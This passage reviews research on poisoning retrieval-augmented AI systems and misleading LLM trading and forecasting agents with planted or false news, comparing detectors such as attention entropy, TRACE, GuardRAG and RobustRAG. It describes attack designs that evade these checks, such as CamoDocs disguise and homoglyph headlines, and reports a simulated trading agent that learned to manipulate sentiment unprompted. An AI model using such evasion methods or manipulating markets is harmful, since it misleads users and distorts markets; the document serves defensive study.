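If five documents receive equal shares of attention, the entropy H is ln 5, or 1.61. If two planted documents receive 40% each and the other three split the remaining 20% equally, H falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when they replaced two of five genuine documents with PoisonedRAG documents, an effect they call "attention collapse".

The D-SCAN detector is a simple classifier that combines this entropy with other measures of attention. On three question sets, its AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times. With a single answer, as in normal use, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88.

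Other detectors use *activations*, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. RevPRAG trains a small classifier, or probe, to distinguish the activations behind poisoned answers from those behind genuine ones. In Ren and colleagues' tests, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.75.

A probe needs labelled examples of attacks, and it may miss attacks unlike those examples. Levi tried to avoid this by learning only from genuine documents. For each question, he had the model summarise up to ten combinations of genuine documents and recorded three signals: the activations in its last layer, the embedding of the summary and the uncertainty. His test then flagged any combination whose signals fell outside the normal range. It missed 486 (19.5%) of the 2,496 combinations that contained planted documents. Summaries worked about as well as answers to the question, so a defender need not know which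 question the attacker is targeting.

Levi calls his study preliminary. He did not measure how often the test flags genuine documents, so its detection rate of about 80% is hard to interpret. The test also needs documents that the operator already knows are genuine, and there may be none for a breaking story.

A simpler method is to ask a language model whether its documents look poisoned. When Ren and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, it did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.53. Its F1 score (also called the F-measure) was about 0.68, but a detector that flags everything would get 0.67, since half of the test cases were attacks. D-SCAN's F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.86 are therefore less impressive than they first appear. With a plain prompt, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUC of 0.79 on HotpotQA, not far below D-SCAN's 0.83.

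Attention collapse may be a sign that a document answers the question directly, rather than that it is false. PoisonedRAG documents give a direct answer, while the genuine documents in these tests mostly held one part of an answer that the model had to piece together. A model would probably concentrate its attention on a direct answer whether it was true or false. To rule this out, researchers would have to include genuine documents that state the correct answer just as directly. D-SCAN also flagged attacks that failed to change the answer, but this fits both explanations.

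### Words that drive the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the words that push a model towards an answer. Their detector, TRACE, takes a fixed phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:", and calculates how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model will produce it:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

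The gradient ∇ with respect to xᵢ, the embedding of token i, measures how sharply the probability of the phrase would change if that embedding changed slightly.

If five planted documents all name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, "Tim Cook" should be among the most influential words in each of them. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps any phrase that appears in at least three or four documents, depending on the setting. It then repeats the calculation with "Tim Cook" in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential words again appear in several documents.

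When TRACE flags an attack, it usually also outputs the false answer that the attacker wanted. It output at least part of that answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. An investigator can check that answer against other sources, whereas an entropy score provides no specific claim to check.

TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks with nearly all the models tested, and its false-positive rate was below 10%, but these figures come from different settings. At a setting that balanced detection against false alarms, it detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean cases. If an attacker targeted 100 out of 10,000 questions, TRACE would raise about 88 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones at this setting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using TRACE as a first screen, followed by a slower check.

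Another test of TRACE used three models and 17 clean cases, in each of which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 20 of the 51 trials, and in 16 of those 20, the answer it flagged as suspicious was correct. Like GuardRAG, TRACE detects agreement among sources, which also occurs when the sources are honest.

### Attackers who avoid the patterns

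Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against attackers who know how it works. When the attackers split their five planted documents into groups of three and two with different content, GuardRAG still removed 99% of them and reduced the ASR from 76% to 6%. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate documents and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that were hardest for it to group. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted documents, and the ASR was 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. Few real attackers would have that feedback, but an attacker who can guess the method could aim for the same result.

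Jung and colleagues built their attack, CamoDocs, on this principle. Its documents surround the false claim with harmless text on the same subject, avoid repeating the question, and vary enough for their embeddings to spread out. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with Llama-3.1-8B against seven defences, including TrustRAG and a check for repeated questions. GuardRAG is not among them.

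| Question set | PoisonedRAG, average | PoisonedRAG, best defence | CamoDocs, average | CamoDocs, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.9% | 7.6% | 60.8% | 29.1% |
| Natural Questions | 41.9% | 6.1% | 31.6% | 9.1% |
| MS MARCO | 42.9% | 11.8% | 24.7% | 15.6% |

The columns for the best defence matter more to an operator, who can choose which defence to use. Against the best defence, CamoDocs beats PoisonedRAG on all three sets, but by a wide margin only on HotpotQA. Its lower averages on the other two suggest that disguise also weakens the attack, probably because a document that doesn't repeat the question is harder to retrieve. Where TrustRAG was the best defence, it had the drawback that Jung and colleagues measured on NeoQA.

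CamoDocs also produces less fluent documents. Their average perplexity is about 400 when measured with GPT-2, an old and small language model. This is far above normal for ordinary prose, and the published example is close to nonsense in places. A human reader would notice this, and a perplexity filter might detect it. Screening documents with a language model did not help much, since the attack success rate on HotpotQA was still 71%.

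Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, assume a more limited attacker, who can plant only one document and knows neither the system's components nor what its users will ask. The attacker guesses likely questions and works them into a long, natural-looking document. *MIRAGE* reports that this attack was more effective and stealthier than earlier ones on three specialised collections, including biomedical and financial documents.

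GuardRAG deletes suspicious groups of documents, so it has no group to delete when an attacker plants only one. TRACE excludes single-document attacks from what it claims to detect. Attention entropy might still work, because one document can dominate a model's attention, but Ren and colleagues tested it only on pairs of PoisonedRAG documents.

These results support combining checks. A planted document has to rank highly, persuade the model, read normally and not look too much like the other planted documents, and succeeding at one of these can make another harder. But each extra check also removes some genuine text. On Natural Questions, attacks on TRIS succeeded 3% of the time with its first two checks, and 9% of the time when Munir and colleagues also ran the memory check on every question. They attribute the increase to the memory check wrongly rejecting genuine documents.

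### Fixed collections and changing sources

All the measurements above come from fixed collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use stored copies of Wikipedia, MS MARCO uses stored web pages, and Ren and colleagues retrieved from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Munir and colleagues describe some of their tests as "live retrieval", meaning that the retriever was running during the test, but the documents did not change.

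Most of the attack success rates for GuardRAG and TRIS also come from small samples of 100 questions per set, so an observed rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 8%.

A live source would differ most in how much honest documents resemble each other. There may be hardly any genuine text to compare with a false post about ACME minutes after it appears, while a true announcement may have 50 rewritten versions within hours. GuardRAG's limit of 0.70 comes from 300 questions about settled facts, and the distances between genuine documents are probably much smaller on the day of a big story. TRACE's thresholds are fixed numbers of documents, and its developers warn that operators must recalibrate them if their systems retrieve more than five documents.

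An operator can measure a detector's false positives without planting any documents. It can take an archived day of news with no known attack, ask the system about the biggest stories as they stood at each hour, and count the true reports the detector would have deleted.

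## How far can fabricated news move sentiment scores and trading agents?

A program that trades on news can act on a false headline before anyone has read it, whereas a wrong answer from a question-answering system usually has to convince a person before it does harm. A sentiment classifier only rates wording as favourable or unfavourable, so changing a word or even a character can mislead it. A trading agent that uses a language model also estimates how an event would affect a share price, so a plainly worded lie about an event may be enough to mislead it.

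### Fooling a sentiment classifier

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied headlines that look normal to people but that programs process differently. Some contain letters from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а", for example, looks like the Latin "a" but has a different code, so a program may not recognise the company's name or the word that makes the news bad. Others contain hidden text that a program copies when it collects the news. The researchers tested nine sentiment models in a trading system that combined each model's rating of the news with a price forecast. According to Wang and Saxena, altering one day of headlines lowered the system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points in the worst case.

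An operator can block much of this without judging whether a headline is true, by converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones and discarding any text that a reader wouldn't see. A word that mixes two alphabets is also suspicious, because genuine English headlines almost never contain one.

These checks don't help when the attacker uses ordinary words. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an older experiment in which researchers misled stock-prediction models by quoting an influential person's tweet with a word or two changed.

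A program may learn to manipulate sentiment without anyone asking it to. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated exchange that replayed five days of real orders for eight shares and one fund. About once a minute, one simulated trader sampled recent social media posts and used RoBERTa, a small language model, to label each as positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It added up the confidence for each label and traded on the label with the highest total, so two positive posts at 0.9 and 0.6 would outweigh one negative post at 0.99.

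The other trader learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with the growth of its portfolio as the reward. At each step it chose how much to buy or sell and, in some runs, how positive or negative its next post should be. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, then wrote the post.

Byrd reports that posting raised the learning trader's profit by 50% on average and deepened the sentiment trader's losses by 14%. The learner's average profit rose from about $533 to $803 a day, while the sentiment trader's average loss rose only from about $17 to $20. The extra $270 therefore didn't come from the sentiment trader, and most of it would have to come from the replayed orders, whose real owners could not react to the simulation. The gain could also be due to chance, because profits varied so much that $270 is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

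Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data used to train the learner. In a test without posts, the learner's profit fell from over $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half-hour. The experiment shows how a program could learn to manipulate sentiment without being told to, but it's weak evidence of how much the program would earn.

### False events compared with injected orders

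Wang and Saxena tested a small GPT-4o-mini trading agent that reasons about events. They wrote 25 false items of five kinds and gave each one to the agent ten times for each of 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil. They did the same with 20 texts containing instructions to the agent. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. They counted any change in the agent's action or order size as a successful attack.

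| Added text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Claimed agreement among several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A general claim that the mood has changed | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All injected orders** | **14%** |

The 14% success rate for injected instructions is a slight underestimate, because a quarter of them tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. Without those, the rate is 16%. Either way, a model that passes a prompt-injection test may still be easy to mislead with false news. About 95% of the successful false news items changed the agent's action, for example from hold to sell, and the rest changed only the size of the order.

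Two of the false events each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repeats. Because the repeats were nearly identical, Wang and Saxena count 15 independent successes per event rather than 150, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate. The 10,000 decisions should not be treated as independent either, because the main comparison used a single trading day and each stock contributed only one market situation.

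The results depended heavily on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators succeeded 91% of the time when it would have held, but only 12% of the time when it would have bought, because the real indicators already supported buying and the invented ones usually didn't outweigh them. False events succeeded 69% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Success rates also ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than the one between the most and least effective kinds of false information.

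Some of the low figures arise because the study counts an attack as successful only if it changes the agent's decision. No attack succeeded when the agent already owned the stock, but only because it was about to sell anyway, so a false report that gave it another reason to sell could not count. The definition probably also favors false good news. Invented reports of better-than-expected earnings succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 22% for worse-than-expected earnings, but most of these tests used agents that owned nothing and had no plan to trade, so bad news gave them little reason to change their decision.

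### Why a filter can't use the cues

Wang and Saxena then reworded some of their most successful items. When they removed the named source or the signs of urgency from a false report of a chief executive's arrest, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%, even though the text still alleged the arrest. Phrases that presented a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. Length made little difference.

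Genuine breaking news contains these cues too, so they are little help in identifying false news. If ACME's chief executive really were arrested, a competent reporter would name a source and write that it had just happened. A filter that blocked such reports would block the news the agent most needs. The agent already does roughly the opposite, trusting reports that contain the cues.

The agent's behaviour is partly reasonable. Leaving the investigators out of a report of an arrest removes a detail that someone could verify, so a careful human would also trust the vaguer version less. The agent's mistake is to treat a named source as evidence without checking whether the source made the claim.

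The size of the effect is uncertain. Each item in this test was about a single stock, with five repeats per wording, so the fall from 100% to 0% comes from one false report about one company. That result is good evidence that wording can determine the outcome, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The agent's response depended on which company a report was about. When Wang and Saxena gave it a false report about one company while it was deciding on another, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on average. Most of the successful attacks involved decisions about Nvidia, which false news about another technology company changed 32% of the time. Some of those changes may be sensible, since news about a large customer can affect a supplier.

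In tests on Apple, Google and Nvidia, one false headline changed the agent's decision every time, even when the researchers placed it among as many as 240 others. A sentiment score averages all the headlines, but the agent looks for important ones, and a dramatic event stands out among routine market commentary. However, the other headlines were repeated from a pool of 12 general items, none of which contradicted the false report. A real feed might soon carry a denial from the company, and nobody has tested how this agent would respond to one.

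### Do better models resist?

Wang and Saxena gave five of their strongest items to two more capable OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, on five stocks.

| Model | False event | Claimed change of mood | Invented indicators | Claimed agreement | All five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

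They argue that a larger model can detect when invented indicators contradict the real ones in its input, whereas a false report of an arrest contradicts nothing there. This is plausible, but the evidence about indicators is thin. Each figure in that column comes from 15 runs (one item, five stocks and three repeats), so the fall from 20% to 0% is a difference of three runs. GPT-5, a newer model designed to reason before it answers, accepted the same invented indicators in nine of its 15 runs.

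The result for false events is firmer because it comes from two items and 30 runs per model. GPT-4o accepted the false events almost as often as GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-5 ignored them on the two stocks where it had no position, but they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on the three where it did. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at resisting false events and worse at resisting invented indicators, although the two models had similar totals of 44% and 45%.

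The way researchers present a false item can also make a model look safer than it is. In their main tests, Wang and Saxena put the item at the end of the feed and labelled it as adversarial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision in these tests, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared unlabelled as the first headline. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 67% to 72%.

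This comparison changed both the item's label and its position, so it can't show which one mattered. It does suggest that a warning from a separate detector might protect some models but not others. Operators who plan to mark suspicious items instead of deleting them should first test whether the mark affects their model's output.

### Small changes to real news

A false report can distort a real event rather than invent one. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered real news about Bitcoin, for example by changing its tone or the stated cause of a price move. Their program kept only versions that stayed close to the original and that a detector was unlikely to flag. It also used the trading agent's reactions to learn which kinds of change worked, something few outside attackers could do.

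Over 60 trading days in March and April 2023, the attack changed the agent's decision on 16 days, or 26.67%. The attack also added a bias, such as overconfidence, to the agent's own instructions, which someone who can only post to a public feed could not do. Without this step, the attack changed 14 decisions, or 23.33%. The published results include no repeated run on clean news, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

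Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that gives the agent a summary of recent price movements and of what followed similar movements in the past. The attack changed 11 decisions with this defence, compared with 16 without it. The summary is meant to make the agent doubt news that doesn't fit the market, but it could also make it ignore genuine surprises. The study doesn't measure how often this happened.

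### Forecasters that read planted articles

Some systems use news to estimate a probability instead of to place a trading order. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested three of these forecasters on 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, mostly from prediction markets. For each question, the forecaster searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles, limited to those crawled before the forecast date. It retrieved 20 articles, had a language model rate their relevance from 1 to 6 and summarised the highest-rated ones. It then made five forecasts and took the median. Lu and Zhang added false articles, written by a language model, to their own copy of the collection.

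The basic forecaster gave some questions less than a 50% chance of "yes". One false article raised the forecast above 50% for 56% of these questions, five articles for 74%, and ten for 89%. One question was whether Tether, which issues a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, would be insolvent in 2025. Five false articles raised that forecast from 15% to 95%.

Some of these changes would have happened without false content. When Lu and Zhang ran the basic forecaster twice without any attack, 12% of its forecasts crossed 50%. When they added five articles that favoured neither answer, 30% of the low forecasts rose above 50%. The false content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. There is no such control for a single article, so the amount to subtract from the 56% is unknown, though it should be more than the 12 points for random variation alone.

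The forecasters were also poor to begin with. Their *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The basic forecaster scored 0.250 with its news articles, the same as answering 50% to every question. Only 15% of the outcomes were "yes", and answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127. False articles that argued for "no" improved the basic forecaster's score to 0.217, because "no" was usually right. Forecasters that overreact to genuine news may be unusually easy to mislead with false news, so these results may not carry over to better systems.

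Stricter filtering for relevance made the attack more effective. The language model gave the false articles an average relevance score of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the false articles addressed the question directly. A forecaster with a stricter filter kept at most five articles, of which 3.7 were false on average. The basic forecaster kept up to ten, of which 4.1 were false on average. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, the attack raised the stricter forecaster's probabilities by 0.22 and the basic one's by 0.18. The stricter forecaster also had different instructions, so the filter may not be the only cause.

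When Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name on the false articles from an obscure website to a major news agency, it made no difference. Wang and Saxena take this to mean that forecasters ignore signs of a source that trading agents use. But Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, while the text still quoted named officials and analysts, whereas Wang and Saxena removed the source from the claim itself. The forecaster also worked from summaries, which may have left out the publisher. Both models could respond to sources named in the text and still ignore the publisher.

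Lu and Zhang tested three defences on the basic forecaster. For each defence, the table lists a result where it worked, then one where it failed under a different attack.

| Defence | Attack | Low forecasts raised above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five false articles | 74% |
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Five, with obscure publishers' names | 14% |
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Five, with accepted publishers' names | 77% |
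| Forecast from each article separately, then take the median | One false article | 18% |
| Forecast from each article separately, then take the median | Five false articles | 52% |
| Remove unusually predictable text | Five, in the model's default wording | No effect, all removed |
| Remove unusually predictable text | Five, in more varied wording | 67% |

The 14% and 18% are close to the rate at which forecasts cross 50% by chance. The publisher list is probably more effective than its 77% suggests. Lu and Zhang relabelled articles in their own files, but a crawler knows which address it fetched a page from. If an operator checked the address instead of the label, the attacker would have to get the article onto an accepted site.

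The predictability filter removes text whose perplexity is too low, rather than too high. The false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news, so a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles caught every false one. When the generating model chose its words more randomly, the median rose to 5.8 and the filter caught only 31% of the false articles. The filter can stop careless attackers while removing few genuine articles, but an attacker who knows about it can easily avoid it.

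### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements, using one false item of each kind on eight stocks. In the linear pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the hierarchical arrangement, three analysts study the company's finances, its technical indicators and market sentiment. An aggregator compares their views and sends a summary to the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. Language models play all these roles.

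| False item | Single agent | Linear | Hierarchical | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Claimed change of mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Claimed agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **29%** | **9%** | **75%** |

Wang and Saxena explain that the hierarchical aggregator weighed the false story against the other analysts' views, so the trader received a hedged summary and usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. The story appeared in an analyst's output in every run of all three arrangements, so a monitor that only searched the agents' messages for it could not distinguish a failed attack from a successful one.

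The 9% may overstate the benefit. Wang and Saxena report that the hierarchical pipeline blocked almost no genuine news, but their feed contained little news that called for a trade. Even without an attack, the pipeline would have traded only one of the eight stocks. They did not test it with a true report of an arrest. Such a report can read exactly like a false one, so a pipeline that ignores the false report should usually ignore the true one too. Some operators would accept that, but an agent that misses real news is less useful.

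A cautious trading setting has a similar drawback. In another set of attacks, success averaged 70% when Wang and Saxena told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when they told it to be conservative. Under the conservative setting, no attacks succeeded on three stocks that the agent would otherwise have held, but 70% still succeeded on two that it would have bought.

Other research on teams of agents, as summarised by Wang and Saxena, has had mixed results. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) added a limited number of harmless-looking social media posts to an analyst's evidence, and found that a well-chosen arrangement of agents and good instructions for the coordinating agent reduced the posts' effect. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) attacked each role in a four-agent system under four arrangements and concluded that none was inherently robust. *TrustTrade* (2026) scores the credibility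 of each agent's report before combining them. It is designed to make decisions steadier when sources are noisy, which is easier than defending against an attacker who tries to look credible.

Wang and Saxena recommend four defences besides the hierarchical pipeline, but they have not tested any of them. An agent could act only on claims that the company itself has signed, require independent feeds to agree, demand stronger evidence for larger orders, or take a smaller position when the source is uncertain. Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt the last two first, because these require only modest changes to an agent. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same researchers found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

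### Why the success rates don't compare

The headline figures in these studies measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One visible item in the feed | Any change in action or quantity | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | News every day, plus the agent's instructions | A different decision from the clean run | 27% |
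| Lu and Zhang | One article in a searchable collection | Low forecasts that rise above 50% | 56% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One day of headlines, by means readers can't see | Fall in annual return | Up to 17.7 points |
| Byrd | The mood of posts in a simulated feed | Rise in the attacker's profit | 50% |

Wang and Saxena's reported success rate is more than twice Liu and colleagues', but the two are not directly comparable. The studies used different assets, agents and kinds of falsehood, and Wang and Saxena chose stocks and a day on which most decisions were to hold. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. In Wang and Saxena's test of 22 invented events, the agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs (55%), but it changed to the action the attacker intended in only 474 (48%).

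A changed decision doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, adding a false news item every day. False bad news cost a $10,000 account an average of $309. False good news earned it an extra $1,309 because it kept the agent invested while most of these stocks were rising, but it also increased the account's largest temporary loss by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' agent made 23.5% on clean news and between 40% and 53% under three other attacks that they compared with their own. Bitcoin was also rising, so an agent could profit even if it bought for bad reasons.

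An operator who watches only profits could therefore miss a successful attack in a rising market. *TradeTrap* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing an agent's decisions over time as well as the final value of its portfolio. It disturbs the agent's market information, strategy, records of what it owns and execution of orders. Only the attacks on market information need no access to the agent itself.

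### Which models the studies cover

None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Lu and Zhang used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and acknowledge that larger ones may be harder to mislead. The most capable models Wang and Saxena tested were GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Promptfoo's catalogue of published attacks lists GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 among the models that Rizvani and colleagues tested.

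The newest models may or may not share these weaknesses. GPT-5's results on false events suggest that better reasoning helps somewhat, but a model with only one report of an arrest can't determine by reasoning alone whether the arrest took place. Wang and Saxena's agent couldn't search for other reports before trading, and a model that can might do much better. Even so, attackers may not face the strongest models, because these cost 10 to 100 times as much per decision as the cheap, fast models that Wang and Saxena expect retail traders to use.

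## Can averaging over many sources cancel the false ones?

Wang and Saxena's trading agent acted on one false headline among 240 others, but a plain average would have given that headline only 1/241 of the weight. *Robust aggregation* goes further by combining inputs so that a limited number of false ones can change the result only a little. The method is mathematically sound, but it assumes an upper limit on the share of false inputs, and no formula can enforce that limit.

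### How much of the input can be false?

Statisticians describe the problem with a *contamination model*:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Here G is the distribution of genuine inputs, H is whatever the attacker chooses to send, and ε is the attacker's share of the inputs. The system receives the mixture F without labels, so it can't simply drop the attacker's inputs. The attacker may also know the formula that combines the inputs.

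The *breakdown point* of a method is the smallest share of false inputs that can push its result as far as the attacker likes. Suppose four price feeds for the same stock report $99, $100, $100 and $101, and a fifth falsely reports $10,000. The mean is $2,080, and a larger false price would raise it further. One false feed can shift the mean by any amount, however many genuine feeds there are, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The median, the middle value after sorting, is still $100. As long as most inputs are genuine, the median stays within the range of the genuine values, so its breakdown point is 50%.

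No formula that treats all inputs alike can be relied on once half of them are false. If half the feeds report $100 and the other half $200, the numbers don't show which half is false.

A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is the share it drops at each end. It uses more of the data than the median does but tolerates fewer false inputs.

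### A sentiment score under attack

Suppose 200 genuine posts about a company have normally distributed ratings with a mean of +0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone plants 50 more posts rated −1, so ε is 20%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 200 genuine posts | +0.10 |
| Mean of all 250 posts | −0.12 |
| 20% trimmed mean | −0.07 |
| Median | −0.03 |
| Mean, counting the 50 planted posts as one | +0.095 |

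The mean is (20 − 50) / 250. The trimmed mean drops the 50 lowest posts, which are the planted ones, but is still negative because it also drops the 50 highest posts, which are genuine. It therefore averages only the less favourable three quarters of the genuine posts. The median moves because the planted posts occupy the 50 lowest places, which puts the middle of the list between the 75th and 76th lowest genuine posts instead of the 100th and 101st.

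The share of false sources is at or below the breakdown point of every formula except the mean, yet all three formulas turn a mildly favourable score into an unfavourable one. The breakdown point marks only total failure, and a much smaller share of false sources can make a score badly misleading.

On a scale with fixed ends, the mean is sometimes safer than the median. One post among 250 can move the mean by at most 2/250, or 0.008, whereas prices have no such limit. An attacker who knows that the operator uses the median could rate the 50 planted posts −0.1 instead of −1. The posts would look much less suspicious, and the mean would fall only to +0.06, but the median would still fall to −0.03, because it depends on which side of the middle a post lies, not how far away it is. With 160 planted posts at −1, still under half of the total, the median is −0.41 and the mean is −0.39.

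Grouping works much better here. If the operator recognises that the 50 posts come from one party, for instance from shared timing or wording, and counts them once, the mean is (20 − 1) / 201, or about +0.09. The attacker's share falls from 20% to 0.5%, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Partial grouping also helps. Recognising only 25 of the 50 brings the mean to −0.03, as good as the median without any grouping. Recognising 40 brings the mean to +0.04 and the median to +0.07. An operator with limited time should therefore probably work out which posts belong together before refining the formula.

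Grouping is risky because the 50 posts may have come from 50 unhappy customers. The correct score would then be −0.12, and the grouped score of +0.095 would hide the change the operator wanted to detect.

### Answering from each document separately

Documents can't be sorted from low to high, so a question-answering system needs another way to limit each one's influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question ten times, each time with only one of the ten retrieved documents. A planted document can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

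The system still has to combine ten differently worded answers. In one version of RobustRAG, it extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. If the question is which mountain is the highest, nine answers might contain "Everest" and one "Fuji". Repeating "Fuji" a hundred times in the planted document doesn't help the attacker, because each answer can add only one to a keyword's count. The system then prompts the model to answer the question again using only the frequent keywords.

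For short answers, Xiang and colleagues discard any "I don't know" responses, then keep a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the remaining answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten usable answers the threshold is two, so one planted document can't add a keyword that no other answer contains. But if only five documents give a usable answer, the threshold drops to one, and a single planted document is enough. The protection is therefore weakest on topics with few sources, which are also the easiest to attack.

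Another version works word by word. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives that word based on each document. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted document can add at most 1 to a word's total. If no word has a clear lead, the system can fall back on the word that the model would choose with no documents.

### What the certificate covers

Because of these limits, we can calculate the worst an attacker could do. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. If nine genuine documents produce six votes for A and three for B, one planted document can raise B only to four, so the answer stays A whatever that document contains. For free text, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords an attacker could make the system keep, have the model answer from each set, and grade the worst answer.

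Their main tests allow one planted document in ten. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the keyword version answered 71 of 100 questions about recent news correctly without an attack. For 38 of the questions, the certificate guarantees that no single planted document could have made the answer wrong, even if its author knew everything about the defence. When Xiang and colleagues tried two actual attacks, accuracy was 72%. The true worst case is somewhere between 38% and 72%, since the certificate may miss some questions that are safe and a better attack may exist.

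With five planted documents out of ten, the certificate covers nothing, as the breakdown point would suggest.

The calculation needs the genuine documents and the correct answer, so an operator can use it to evaluate the method on a test set but not to check whether the answer to a live question is safe. RobustRAG also works poorly when the answer requires facts from two documents, because no single document is enough. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer and left the others to future work.

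### Keeping the documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but then uses the answers to choose documents. A second model checks whether each pair of answers is contradictory, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The model then answers from the full text of the chosen documents, which preserves detail that a list of keywords would lose.

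Suppose ten documents mention ACME's finance chief. Six imply that she is in office, two report that she has resigned, and two don't address the question, so the system drops them. The six conflict with the two reports of her resignation, so the system keeps the six as the largest consistent set. This removes the false reports if the resignation is a hoax, but if she resigned an hour ago, it removes the only two correct documents. Most web pages on a subject are often out of date, so a defence that keeps the majority tends to be slow to accept true news.

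The search is quick for small sets. Twenty documents have about a million possible subsets, which an ordinary computer can check in milliseconds. Producing the separate answers and comparing them in pairs takes longer.

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction model makes few enough errors, the probability that the chosen set contains no planted document approaches 1 as the number of documents grows. This doesn't guarantee a high probability for only ten documents. The limit on errors is also strict. With two planted documents in ten, the model must wrongly report a conflict between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time, and with four in twenty, less than about 3%. The model they use is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Short answers to the same question may be easier to compare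 than the benchmark sentences, so the model might still meet the limit, but these results give little reason to assume that it does.

An attacker may also avoid contradicting the genuine documents. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted document must push the output away from the content of genuine documents, and that this will show up as a conflict. Their argument is convincing when a question has one answer, but less so for a question such as which headphones to buy, where an attacker can praise the usual three models in a planted page and add a fourth.

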